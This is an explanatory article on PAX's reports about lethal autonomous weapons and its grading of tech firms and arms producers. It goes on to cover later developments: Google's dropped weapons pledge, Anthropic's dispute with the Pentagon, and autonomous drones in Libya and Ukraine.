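# Daan Kayser and the PAX reports on tech companies and autonomous weapons

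## Who is Daan Kayser, and which reports did he write?

Daan Kayser leads the work on autonomous weapons at PAX, a Dutch peace organisation based in Utrecht. Since 2017 he and his colleagues have written reports on weapons that can select and attack people without a human making that decision. Some of the reports compare what European governments have told the United Nations about such weapons. Others cover the armies, companies and universities that might build them. One of these, *Don’t be evil?* (August 2019), graded 50 technology companies on their stance. Kayser's colleague Frank Slijper alone wrote the matching PAX study of 50 arms producers, *Slippery Slope* (2019).

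PAX first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011, according to its web page *Killer Robots*. In 2013 it founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations. The coalition had 129 member organisations in late 2019 and now has more than 270, in over 70 countries. It has consistently called for a treaty that rejects automated killing and keeps the use of force under human control, a demand it repeated to delegates in New York (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

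Kayser takes part in the campaign through his job at PAX, which contributes research, lobbying and public campaigning. Other people run the coalition. UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, lists Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, and Elizabeth Minor, its policy manager, as the campaign's delegates to a November 2025 meeting in Geneva. The PAX reports are therefore research by people who have already taken a side, and PAX says so openly on its web page, which calls fully autonomous weapons "fundamentally unacceptable".

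Daan Kayser is probably still PAX's project leader for autonomous weapons, though the evidence is weaker than an announcement. Clingendael Spectator's *Daan Kayser*, an undated author profile in the magazine of a Dutch think tank, gives him that title and places him in PAX's Humanitarian Disarmament team. PAX's own page, online in March 2026, gives him the same title and lists him as the contact. That page is also undated, but it mentions a 2024 UN resolution that does not appear in a copy of the page from the middle of that year, so PAX revised the text after the resolution and kept his name on it.

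### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The PAX reports of 2019 and 2020 both define a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. Because the definition covers only selecting and attacking targets, a machine can do many other things by itself and still fall outside it. Slijper lists take-off, landing, navigation and refuelling as military uses of AI that are not necessarily a problem.

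A drone can fly autonomously and still leave the use of its weapons to a person. Gronlund (2019), in *State of AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute that condenses a PAX report of the same name, mentions a Russian drone then under development that was to take off, carry out its mission and land without human help, but would need a person's approval before using its weapons. The Mini Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area until a target is found and then destroys itself in the attack. It has a range of 100 km and can stay up for two hours. The manufacturer says it waits for a target to appear and then attacks within seconds. If nobody has to approve the attack, whoever launched the drone may not know what it will hit, or when. Slijper does not call such munitions lethal autonomous weapons, but writes that they risk crossing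 that line.

A single machine can fall on either side of the line. South Korea has used an armed sentry robot, the SGR-A1, in the demilitarised zone on its border with the North. The robot has a supervised mode and an unsupervised one, in which it identifies intruders, tracks them and can fire without further human action. The gun is the same in both modes, so an outsider looking at the hardware could not tell which kind of weapon it was, which makes it hard to compile a list of offenders. Slijper, Beck and Kayser (2019) acknowledged this problem in *State of AI*. Because not all the technical information is public, they declined to draw conclusions from the weapons' apparent levels of autonomy.

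PAX's web page now also uses a wider term, "autonomous weapon". It means any weapon that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor readings, so that for some time after activation it can attack without direct human approval. PAX would ban those that operate without meaningful human control and regulate the rest, so the scope of the ban depends almost entirely on what "meaningful human control" means.

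Roughly, it means enough human understanding, judgement and power to intervene that a person, not the machine, decides on the use of force. Governments and campaigners dispute how much is enough. Having a person approve each target is not sufficient if that person has only two seconds to look at it. Belgium told other governments in March 2019 that the longer a weapon operates and the wider the area it covers, the less certain its user can be about when, where and why it will strike. Kayser and Beck (2019) reproduce the statement in *Convergence?*.

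Some governments prefer looser wording. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as Slijper and colleagues point out, does not define it. When people took the phrase to require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must act before the weapon can fire, a department spokesperson advised them not to use that term. The spokesperson's reason was that the directive does not use it. More recently, UN negotiators have worked with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed a background paper on that wording and called the concept related to its own. The two are probably related rather than equivalent, since a government that accepts "context-appropriate" control can still argue that some contexts call for hardly any.

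### The law of war and the talks in Geneva

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how armed forces may fight. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions to spare civilians, and refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Slijper, Beck and Kayser think it unlikely that a lethal autonomous weapon could tell civilians from combatants properly or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. They also see an accountability vacuum. If the weapon kills unlawfully, it is unclear whom a court should hold responsible, because the commander did not pick the victim and the programmer was never on the battlefield.

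The United States disagreed in April 2018, telling other governments that autonomy and machine learning could help armies apply these rules and reduce the risk to civilians. Part of this disagreement is about facts, and the answer may well vary with the weapon and the place. It is much easier for software to home in on a warship's radar on the open sea than to recognise a fighter in a crowded street. Better sensors would not remove the accountability problem, however.

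No binding international rule has been made specifically for autonomous weapons, such as one that sets the minimum human control a lawful weapon must have. However, in 2018 government experts listed possible guiding principles, one of which affirms that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including lethal autonomous ones. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, therefore goes too far, taken literally, when it writes that no binding international law governs the use of autonomous weapons.

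Governments have discussed such a rule mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that are especially harmful or strike indiscriminately. The talks began in 2014 as informal meetings of experts, and in December 2016 the member states decided to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. According to UNODA, the group has a mandate to draft elements of an "instrument" by consensus, without prejudging its nature. This means the draft could become a treaty or something weaker, and a small minority can hold it up.

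### The Reprogramming War series

PAX did not want to leave the matter to diplomats alone. In *Don't Be Evil*, an opinion article published in Clingendael Spectator in September 2019, Kayser argued that technology companies should care because armed forces increasingly look to them for help. A company that has never said what work it would refuse, he wrote, may find that its products have contributed to a lethal autonomous weapon.

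This concern led PAX to plan a series of four reports, each on a different group that might help develop the weapons: states, technology companies, arms producers and universities. PAX called the project Reprogramming War, although the first report is headed "Engaging the private sector". Its stated aims were to inform the public, dissuade companies and scientists from contributing, and work with them on guidelines that would keep their work out of such weapons.

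*State of AI*, published in April 2019, was the first report in the series. It covers AI policy, military projects and state ties with companies and universities in the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea. PAX turned to the private sector because states mostly commission weapons from others, and technology firms and university departments now take part in work that once belonged to the arms industry. The report's best-known example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017 to have software sift the enormous quantity of video that the US military collects. After its employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew its contract for the project. Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller firm Clarifai continued working on it.

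The reports on technology companies and arms producers followed in August and November 2019, both with grades for individual firms.

The report on universities came last, in February 2020. *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020) opens with a South Korean case. In February 2018 the technical university KAIST announced a collaboration with the arms producer Hanwha Systems on AI for weapons. (Slijper's list of arms producers includes the SGR-A1 sentry robot under Hanwha.) Scientists called for a boycott of KAIST, which then gave public assurances that it would not develop autonomous weapons. Beck, Beenes and Kayser take the case as evidence that universities matter to this technology and that scientists can stop a project.

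KAIST is a good example for their purpose, perhaps an unusually good one, because the university and its partner had explicitly announced that they meant to join a global competition in autonomous arms. Most military funding for universities is described more vaguely. The US Department of Defense was the third largest sponsor of academic research in the country, and Carnegie Mellon University reported spending $172 million from the department in the year to June 2017. Carnegie Mellon also worked on OFFSET, a military research programme on swarms of drones and ground robots for use in cities. In Britain, a survey by the group Drone Wars UK found 14 universities with defence ministry funding for drones and autonomous systems. Tsinghua University in Beijing received 100 million yuan, about €13 million, for research into joint combat operations by humans and machines.

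None of this proves that any of these universities was building a lethal autonomous weapon, and Beck and colleagues do not claim it. They write that military collaboration is not necessarily a problem, and that researchers often cannot know a technology's end use when they first develop it. They ask universities to publish a policy on which AI work they will and will not do.

### The reports on Europe, and who wrote what

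Kayser's other line of work started earlier and is aimed at diplomats. *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017) sets out the positions of European states on lethal autonomous weapons, based partly on the states' answers to written questions. *Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck, 2018) updated the survey, and PAX launched it at the UN in Geneva. *Convergence?*, published a year later, has a narrower scope. It draws on what governments said at a single meeting in March 2019, mainly about the human role in the use of force and the options for new rules, and finds more agreement among them than one might have expected.

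Four years later, he returned to the weapons themselves. In *Increasing complexity*, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) ask how people can keep meaningful control as artificial intelligence, automatic target recognition and swarming advance.

| Report | Date | Subject | Authors as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keeping Control* | October 2017 | Positions of European states | Daan Kayser, Stepan Denk |
| *Crunch Time* | November 2018 | Positions of European states, update | Daan Kayser, Alice Beck |
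| *State of AI* | April 2019 | Military AI in seven countries | Frank Slijper, Alice Beck, Daan Kayser |
| *Don’t be evil?* | August 2019 | 50 technology companies | Frank Slijper, Alice Beck, Daan Kayser, Maaike Beenes |
| *Slippery Slope* | November 2019 | 50 arms producers worldwide | Frank Slijper |
| *Convergence?* | November 2019 | Positions of European states, update | Daan Kayser, Alice Beck |
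| *Conflicted intelligence* | February 2020 | Universities | Alice Beck, Maaike Beenes, Daan Kayser |
| *Increasing complexity* | October 2023 | Trends in weapon autonomy | Daan Kayser, Marius Pletsch |

Kayser co-wrote *Don't Be Evil?* with three others and *Convergence?* with one other. He did not write *Slippery Slope*, but a reader could easily think he did, because PAX published it in the same month as *Convergence?*, under the preceding serial number, and printed his email address near the front as the contact for the whole project. Slijper also thanks him there, together with Beck and Beenes.

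Gronlund quotes Kayser and calls him the lead author of *State of AI*, but the printed credits list Slijper first and don't name a lead author. Kayser was the project's contact person, and Gronlund may have taken him for its main writer. The safest way to cite the report is by the three names in their printed order. In a team this small, we can only guess who drafted which pages. Kayser and Slijper are each named in all eight reports, either as an author or in the acknowledgments.

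## How did PAX grade companies, and what do the grades show?

In *Don't be evil?*, PAX graded 50 technology companies on what they were willing to promise, weighed against what it could find out about their military work. It rated seven "best practice", 22 "medium concern" and 21 "high concern". The grades don't measure how autonomous a company's products are. PAX's researchers did not claim that they do, but its publicity in August 2019 made this less clear, and some of the press missed it.

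### Choosing and questioning the technology companies

The companies came from 12 countries, with 20 in the United States and nine in China. Each worked in at least one of six fields that PAX considered relevant: big tech, hardware, AI software, pattern recognition, flying drones and ground robots. PAX looked at their public statements, policies and military contracts. It also sent each company a short survey about its current activities and its policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

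PAX then applied three criteria: whether the company was developing technology that could be relevant to such weapons, whether it worked on relevant military projects, and whether it had committed not to contribute to the weapons. The first criterion can hardly have distinguished the companies, since PAX had picked them for their relevant technology. The grade depended on the other two and, in practice, on whether the company replied to the survey.

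*New Report* (Gronlund, 2019), another summary for the Future of Life Institute, explains how PAX assigned the grades. PAX graded a company "best practice" if it had an explicit policy to keep its technology out of lethal autonomous weapons, and "high concern" if it worked on military uses of relevant technology and did not reply to PAX. "Medium concern" covered both companies that did such military work but told PAX they were not working on autonomous weapons and companies with no known military work that did not reply. The grade is therefore not really a midpoint, since Apple received it with no known military projects and IBM received it with several.

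Klare (2019) describes the grades differently in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*, writing that a company with military work that refused to answer could get medium concern. This must be a mistake, because he lists the same companies under high concern.

The seven best practice companies gave PAX these assurances:

| Company | Country | Business | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Dynamics | UK | Autonomous drones | Will not weaponise its products |
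| Arbe Robotics | Israel | Technology for autonomous vehicles | Will have customers confirm that they make no military use of its technology |
| General Robotics | Israel | Ground robots | A person must supervise and take the final decision |
| Google | US | AI, facial recognition | Its AI principles exclude weapons, and it reviews new projects |
| Hivemapper | US | 3-D maps from video | Its founder wants people to control all lethal decisions |
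| SoftBank | Japan | Telecoms, robotics | Has no weapons business and no intention to develop military technology |
| VisionLabs | Russia | Visual recognition | Its contracts prohibit military use, and it monitors what its partners build |

These vary a lot in strength. VisionLabs described a ban in its contracts and a way of checking on it. SoftBank described only an intention, and it had bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics, which had links to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Percepto, an Israeli maker of patrol drones for industry, told PAX that lethal weapons were completely outside the scope of its work. That is not obviously weaker than SoftBank's answer, yet Percepto got medium concern. (Strictly, the rule has no place for a civilian company that replies without making a commitment.)

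General Robotics got the top grade even though it makes the Dogo, an armed robot for urban combat. PAX was grading companies on human control over lethal force, not on whether they made weapons, and an operator controls the Dogo remotely.

### Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. They declared that “Google should not be in the business of war”. That June the company decided not to renew its Maven contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Google dropped this promise in 2025.

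Even in 2019, the promise was narrower than what the employees had asked for, since plenty of military work does not have injury as its main purpose. However, Google told PAX that it had set up a formal review of new projects and deals and had completed more than 100 reviews. PAX does not say how many projects these reviews stopped.

IBM's grade of medium concern is harder to explain. The company had built supercomputers for nuclear weapons research, and in 2019 it was doing research on military intelligence for the US Marine Corps. It told PAX that it was not currently developing lethal autonomous weapons, which does not commit it to avoiding them in future. PAX's press release, *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, defines high concern as having relevant technology, military projects and no commitment. IBM fits that definition, so PAX must have given its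 reply considerable weight.

Amazon did not answer. Police forces used its facial recognition software, and it was bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Pentagon and to soldiers in the field. Its chief executive had argued that if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department, “this country is going to be in trouble”. IBM had also bid for JEDI but failed to qualify. The two companies did different military work, but both did enough to meet the second criterion. Their grades differed because of one sentence from IBM about what it was doing at the time.

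Microsoft was the other JEDI bidder. In November 2018 it won a $480 million contract to supply the US military with 100,000 HoloLens headsets, augmented reality goggles originally meant for technicians, doctors and gamers. Gronlund lists Microsoft's position on lethal autonomous weapons as unclear, and PAX graded the company as high concern.

PAX was more generous to Hivemapper, grading it “best practice” on rather thin evidence. The company's founder wrote that “we absolutely want to see a world where humans are in control” of lethal decisions, but this expresses a hope and doesn't specify who may buy the software. The founder had also signed a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, though one person's signature doesn't establish a company policy.

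PAX applied the second criterion more loosely than it was written. The criterion concerns military projects, but Gronlund lists only police uses for the Chinese facial recognition companies SenseTime and Yitu, which PAX graded high concern. Their competitor Megvii also advertised its help to the police, but PAX graded it medium concern.

### The arms producers

Three months later Slijper's *Slippery Slope* graded 50 arms producers, and the results were much worse. It rated four as best practice, 16 as medium concern and 30 as high concern. Slijper began with companies in the top 20 of two rankings of arms producers, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the magazine Defense News. He added companies from further down the top 100 that were active in unmanned systems, and a dozen smaller niche producers.

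In its survey, PAX asked each company whether it was currently researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them, and whether it had a position or policy to ensure that its work did not contribute to such weapons. Eleven companies responded, and eight of them answered the questions. Northrop Grumman was the only American company to respond.

The "best practice" grade means different things for the seven technology companies and the four arms producers that received it. A technology company was supposed to promise that its products would stay out of lethal autonomous weapons. An arms producer had to explain how people keep control of the weapons it makes. QinetiQ, a British arms producer graded "best practice", prohibits developing any system that can fire without human intervention, and it supplies armed robots within that limit. The second criterion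 also changed, from relevant military projects to "increasingly autonomous weapons".

The printed rule for arms producers doesn't fully separate the grades either. A company that worked on relevant weapons technology and explained how it ensured human control fits the definitions of both medium concern and best practice, because such an explanation is enough for best practice. Slijper must therefore have judged how clear each explanation was.

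The wording of a company's reply could affect its grade. BAE Systems wrote that there needs to be “human input” over the use of force, and Slijper points out that “input” suggests a more distant role than “control”. BAE did not get the best practice grade, although in 2018 it had told the German organisation Facing Finance that a human should always be in the loop for decisions on lethal force.

PAX graded the Italian company Leonardo "best practice". Leonardo told PAX that its position was in line with recognised standards for a human in the loop or *on* the loop. A person on the loop supervises and can step in, but the weapon doesn't have to wait for approval. Leonardo also part-owns MBDA, which makes the Dual-Mode Brimstone missile. Slijper quotes SIPRI's description of the Brimstone as the only guided munition then in operation that could select its own targets. The user assigns an area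 and a type of target, and the missile has no mode that keeps a human in the loop. PAX gave the best-practice grade for having a worked-out position, and Slijper concedes that some of the four companies that got it may still make weapons with a degree of autonomy.

The other best practice companies were Milrem, an Estonian maker of ground vehicles, and Volvo's French subsidiary Arquus. Milrem told PAX that it was developing autonomy only for driving. Its THeMIS vehicle would find its own way between waypoints but could not select targets. Several large arms companies had mounted weapons on the vehicle, so Milrem's assurance depended partly on its partners. Milrem replied that it always chose partners who shared its position.

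Slijper was most worried about loitering munitions, and his main example was the Kargu, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. The Kargu weighs less than 7 kg, has a range of 15 km and can stay in the air for 30 minutes. STM had delivered about 150 of them to the Turkish armed forces, was working on adding facial recognition, and claimed that up to 30 could attack together as a swarm.

New Scientist concluded that Turkey would be the first country to use drones able to find, track and kill people without human intervention. STM claimed only that its Kargu drone could “autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of the target coordinates”, so a person would at least choose the place. Facial recognition is more troubling because it could let the drone select which person to attack.

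The Mini Harpy is just as hard to classify. Israel Aerospace Industries promises an attack within seconds, but also says the operator can stop it at any stage. Both may be true, but being able to call off an attack in those few seconds gives the operator much less control than having to approve it. The company declined to take part in PAX's survey, and PAX rated it "high concern".

### How much weight the grades can bear

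Not replying to PAX's survey could worsen a company's grade. This seems fair for Amazon, which is large enough to answer a short survey if it wants to. It is less fair to CASC, a Chinese state-owned producer of loitering munitions, which may never have seen the questions. Email to the only public address PAX could find for CASC bounced, and the company's website had no contact form. Slijper reports this in a note but still names CASC among the companies of high concern for lacking a clear policy. He also found that European companies replied much more often than American ones, so differences in grades between regions partly reflect different response rates.

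PAX chose companies for their relevance, not at random, so seven out of 50 is not an estimate of how common good policies are in the industry. According to Kayser, more than 240 companies and organisations had signed a pledge by September 2019 never to develop, produce or use lethal autonomous weapons, so Klare goes too far when he writes that only a handful of global technology firms have explicit policies.

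PAX did not audit the promises, and would have struggled to, because it had no access to VisionLabs' contracts or Google's reviews. Public sources were also of limited help. Slijper describes how arms producers used "autonomous" as a selling point for years, and how many switched to "human in the loop" once the weapons became controversial. Lockheed Martin called its LRASM anti-ship missile autonomous until 2014. The Pentagon maintained that it was only semi-autonomous, but officials would not explain how it selects targets because that information is classified. Outsiders cannot settle such a question from brochures, so PAX was right not to draw conclusions about how autonomous the products actually were.

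PAX's press release was less careful. It named Microsoft and Amazon among the “highest risk” companies that “might be putting the world at risk through killer robot development”. The word “might” hedges the claim, but the survey gave no evidence that either company was developing such a weapon. In the same release Slijper asked why the companies were not denying it. That is a reasonable question, but their failure to deny it is weak evidence that they were doing it.

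Some news outlets then dropped the “may” from the claim that companies may be putting the world at risk. The South China Morning Post ran an Agence France-Presse story, *US tech giants ‘putting world at risk of killer AI’, study finds*, which listed Amazon, Microsoft and Intel among the companies putting the world at risk. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, kept the “may” in *Leading tech companies may be putting world at risk of killer AI*, which quoted Slijper but none of the companies. An article in International Business Times called the survey “vitally important” and described its finding more accurately, saying that many large companies had no comprehensive policy to prevent the use of their technology in killer robots.

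Coverage of *Slippery Slope* contained similar errors. Quartz's *With no laws to stop them* stated that at least 30 arms producers had no policy against such weapons and were reportedly developing them. Slijper had made the much weaker claim that they were working on relevant technologies. Quartz also attributed the Mini Harpy's range and flight time to the older Harpy, which can fly for up to nine hours.

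### What PAX asked companies to do

PAX meant the grades to put pressure on companies, and its demands were fairly modest. It asked companies to commit publicly to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons, and to adopt a written policy under which an ethics committee would assess every new project and the company would examine the possible uses of all the technology it develops. Contracts, especially with defence ministries and arms producers, would include a clause against use in lethal autonomous weapons. PAX also wanted companies to tell employees what they are working on and let them discuss it openly. Arms producers got nearly the same list, except that they were to make meaningful human control part of the design of their weapons. PAX's blog post *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* also encouraged employees to raise concerns themselves.

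In his Clingendael article, Kayser argues that companies should set public limits on the use of their technology in advance. His argument starts from dual-use technology, which a company can build for a harmless purpose and an army can then use for another, as happened with the HoloLens. His best example is the DroneBullet, a small drone from the Canadian company AerialX that looks like a miniature missile, flies at up to 200 km/h and destroys other drones. Its software identifies and tracks a target and checks it against an approved set. Kayser writes that it is easy to imagine the same software with a different set of targets, and AerialX was already working on a version with a warhead. By the time a customer asks for the new version, it is late to start thinking about limits. Kayser wants the limits to be public because the debate needs facts about what limits companies set. Slijper adds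 that each public statement strengthens the norm of human control.

Some executives rejected restrictions altogether. The founder of SparkCognition, an American AI company that PAX graded "high concern", believed limits on autonomous weapons would stifle progress and innovation. Others thought technology companies had a duty to work with the military, and Hivemapper's founder warned that authoritarian states would otherwise catch up with the United States. This second objection mostly doesn't apply to Kayser's proposal. He accepts that armies may use AI for navigation or refuelling, and a company could adopt everything on PAX's list and still sell to the Pentagon.

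A more serious problem is that the contract clause works best for specialised products. VisionLabs can plausibly monitor what a partner builds with its recognition software, but a company that runs cloud computing for an entire defence ministry would find it much harder to know how the ministry uses it, particularly if the work is secret.

Public pressure also affects some companies more than others. Google and Amazon have employees and consumers who may object, while companies such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon do almost all their business with armed forces and, as Quartz notes, have little to fear from consumers. Slijper told Quartz that arms producers develop these weapons because they believe armies want them. If so, a producer that refuses to make them may lose the order to a competitor.

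PAX never presented company policies as a substitute for law. Slijper wanted states to lead with a ban, because he expected an arms race to push less responsible companies into developing autonomous weapons. Some in industry agreed that law was needed. The head of Animal Dynamics told PAX that trying to halt the technical development of autonomy was futile, but that legislation against its harmful uses was urgent. In early 2019 the BDI, the federation of German industry, called on its government to advocate a binding ban on systems in which a machine makes the final decision to use a weapon against people.

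## What have companies done since 2019, and are such weapons in use?

In February 2025 Google, the best known of the companies PAX graded "best practice", dropped its promise not to make AI for weapons. In April 2026 it agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work. Anthropic, an AI developer founded after PAX compiled its list, kept a limit on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed. Drones have probably begun to kill people without a person picking the target, though most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the war in Ukraine.

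### Google's new principles and its Pentagon deal

Google's 2018 list of forbidden uses covered weapons and any other technology “whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury”. The company would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. The copy in Google's *AI Principles* ends with a caution that the list “may evolve”, so the company did not present it as permanent.

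Google's new principles have no list of forbidden uses. *Responsible AI*, the post that announced them, names three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development, and collaboration. In it, Google promised to stay consistent with “widely accepted principles of international law and human rights” and to assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the risks. Weapons can now pass this test. In 2018 Google applied a similar test to technologies likely to cause overall harm, but it excluded weapons regardless of the benefits.

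James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the Google executives who wrote the post, gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and governments and standards bodies had published frameworks that companies could follow. They also wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Only this last argument has much to do with weapons; the others are reasons to revise the principles, but hardly to delete that clause. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration, which is suggestive but doesn't establish a motive.

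Google's military work then grew. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of paperwork on these deals, a kind of source PAX did not have in 2019. The Intercept obtained the pages, many of them heavily redacted, by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to “warfighting”.

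The April 2026 deal extended Google's contract to classified networks, which the military uses for mission planning and weapons targeting, among other things. The Information first reported the terms, and Reuters repeated them in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post but could not verify the wording. Both sides reportedly agree that the AI “should not be used for” autonomous weapons without “appropriate human oversight and control”. The clause also mentions target selection, so it is broader in one respect than a ban on weapons that fire by themselves. However, the contract gives Google no right to “control or veto” lawful government decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. If the reported wording is accurate, Google has no power to enforce the clause on autonomous weapons.

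The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the company signed the deal even though more than 600 employees had urged its chief executive not to agree to classified work. A larger protest in 2018 had led Google to leave Project Maven. Google's spokesperson called providing access to its commercial models, on standard industry terms, a responsible way to support national security.

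Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected publicly that Google “can't veto usage”. He later left, and writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he had fought the deal from inside the company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she also objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and weapons manufacturers.

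### Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and Anduril

Google shares the Nimbus contract with Amazon, so both companies serve the same military customer. PAX had given them opposite grades, "best practice" for Google and "high concern" for Amazon.

Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that Israel used AI powered by Microsoft to pick targets in Gaza. Under PAX's definition, software that proposes targets is not a lethal autonomous weapon if a person really decides on each attack. But Gault reports that the Israeli military did not thoroughly vet the lists of people generated by another targeting system, Lavender. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Gault that people trust such systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers usually are. A company could keep a promise to stay out of autonomous weapons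 while its software does most of the target selection.

Palantir, an American data analysis company, is open about its part in targeting. According to UNITED24 Media, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company's software was responsible for most targeting operations in Ukraine. Karp was describing his own product, so he may have overstated its share.

Anduril was founded to make military technology and sells autonomous systems. In October 2026 it showed three new ones in Sydney. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, also helps shape government policy as one of the leads of Project Meridian, a Pentagon initiative to guide the development of AI-powered autonomous weapons.

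### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an “any lawful use” term in its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion.

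Anthropic refused. It told the press that the department's new contract language made “virtually no progress” on preventing the two uses (Fortune, 2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supports military work in general. He calls partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy, and accepts that even fully autonomous ones may prove critical. He objects that today's AI is not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. Anthropic offered to help make the systems more reliable, but the department did not accept.

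This is a narrower objection than PAX's. Better software might satisfy Anthropic, but it would not satisfy PAX.

The Pentagon did not want a supplier's warnings to restrict it. There is a reasonable case for this, since voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. Amodei makes this point about surveillance, where he thinks the law has not caught up with AI. It also applies to autonomous weapons, since no binding international rule specifies how much human control they need.

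The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

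Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. A federal judge in California found in the summer that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department “reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design” to block functions it considered necessary. The fear is understandable, because an AI developer can change how a model behaves without a customer noticing. But the case was about supply chain security, so the ruling doesn't show whether Amodei was right about the weapons. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

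OpenAI has a deal for classified work but, like Google, names autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as red lines. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. On paper, that gives it more control than Google, since a safety mechanism can make a model refuse a request. Critics told Axios that the companies' commitments depend on contract language that is not legally binding.

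### Did the grades and pledges hold up?

PAX did not offer its grades as forecasts, and a handful of companies is too few to test them that way. A "best practice" grade can go out of date quickly, since Google dropped its weapons promise less than seven years after making it. Microsoft and Amazon have kept working with armed forces, as their grades would suggest, but their large military contracts in 2019 were already good evidence that they would.

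Anthropic is the better test of Kayser's advice because it had done much of what he asked of companies. It had a public limit and a clause in its contracts, and it kept both under heavy pressure. But the Pentagon could still turn to Google, OpenAI and xAI, so a company can honor its pledge without keeping the technology out of weapons.

The quarrel with Anthropic may still do some good, because it made public many of the facts about companies' limits that Kayser had wanted. By April, advocates of legal safeguards told Axios that interest in Congress was growing. One group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted a "five-second rule", arguing that an operator without at least a few seconds to think becomes a rubber stamp.

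The companies' main argument for military work is that democracies need good AI to defend themselves. Anthropic fully accepts this and still sets a limit, so the argument supports selling to the Pentagon but doesn't determine the terms.

### Libya, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Slijper feared in 2019 that loitering munitions would start to choose their own targets. With most AI drones in Ukraine, an operator still picks the target and software takes over for the final approach, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian drone of this kind, the Tyuvik, whose developers announced serial production in May 2025. In three reported attacks, weapons may have chosen their own targets.

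The earliest involved the Kargu, the Turkish drone that worried Slijper most. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya wrote that drones and loitering munitions, including the Kargu, had hunted down the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. The panel called the Kargu a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not explain how it knew that the drones chose their own targets during the attack, and it did not report that a Kargu had killed anyone.

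The position of STM, the Kargu's manufacturer, is unclear. The head of STM said after the UN report that the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button. But STM also advertises a fully autonomous mode that uses computer vision to strike fixed or moving targets, according to Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*. It is not known whether a person or the drone chose the targets in Libya.

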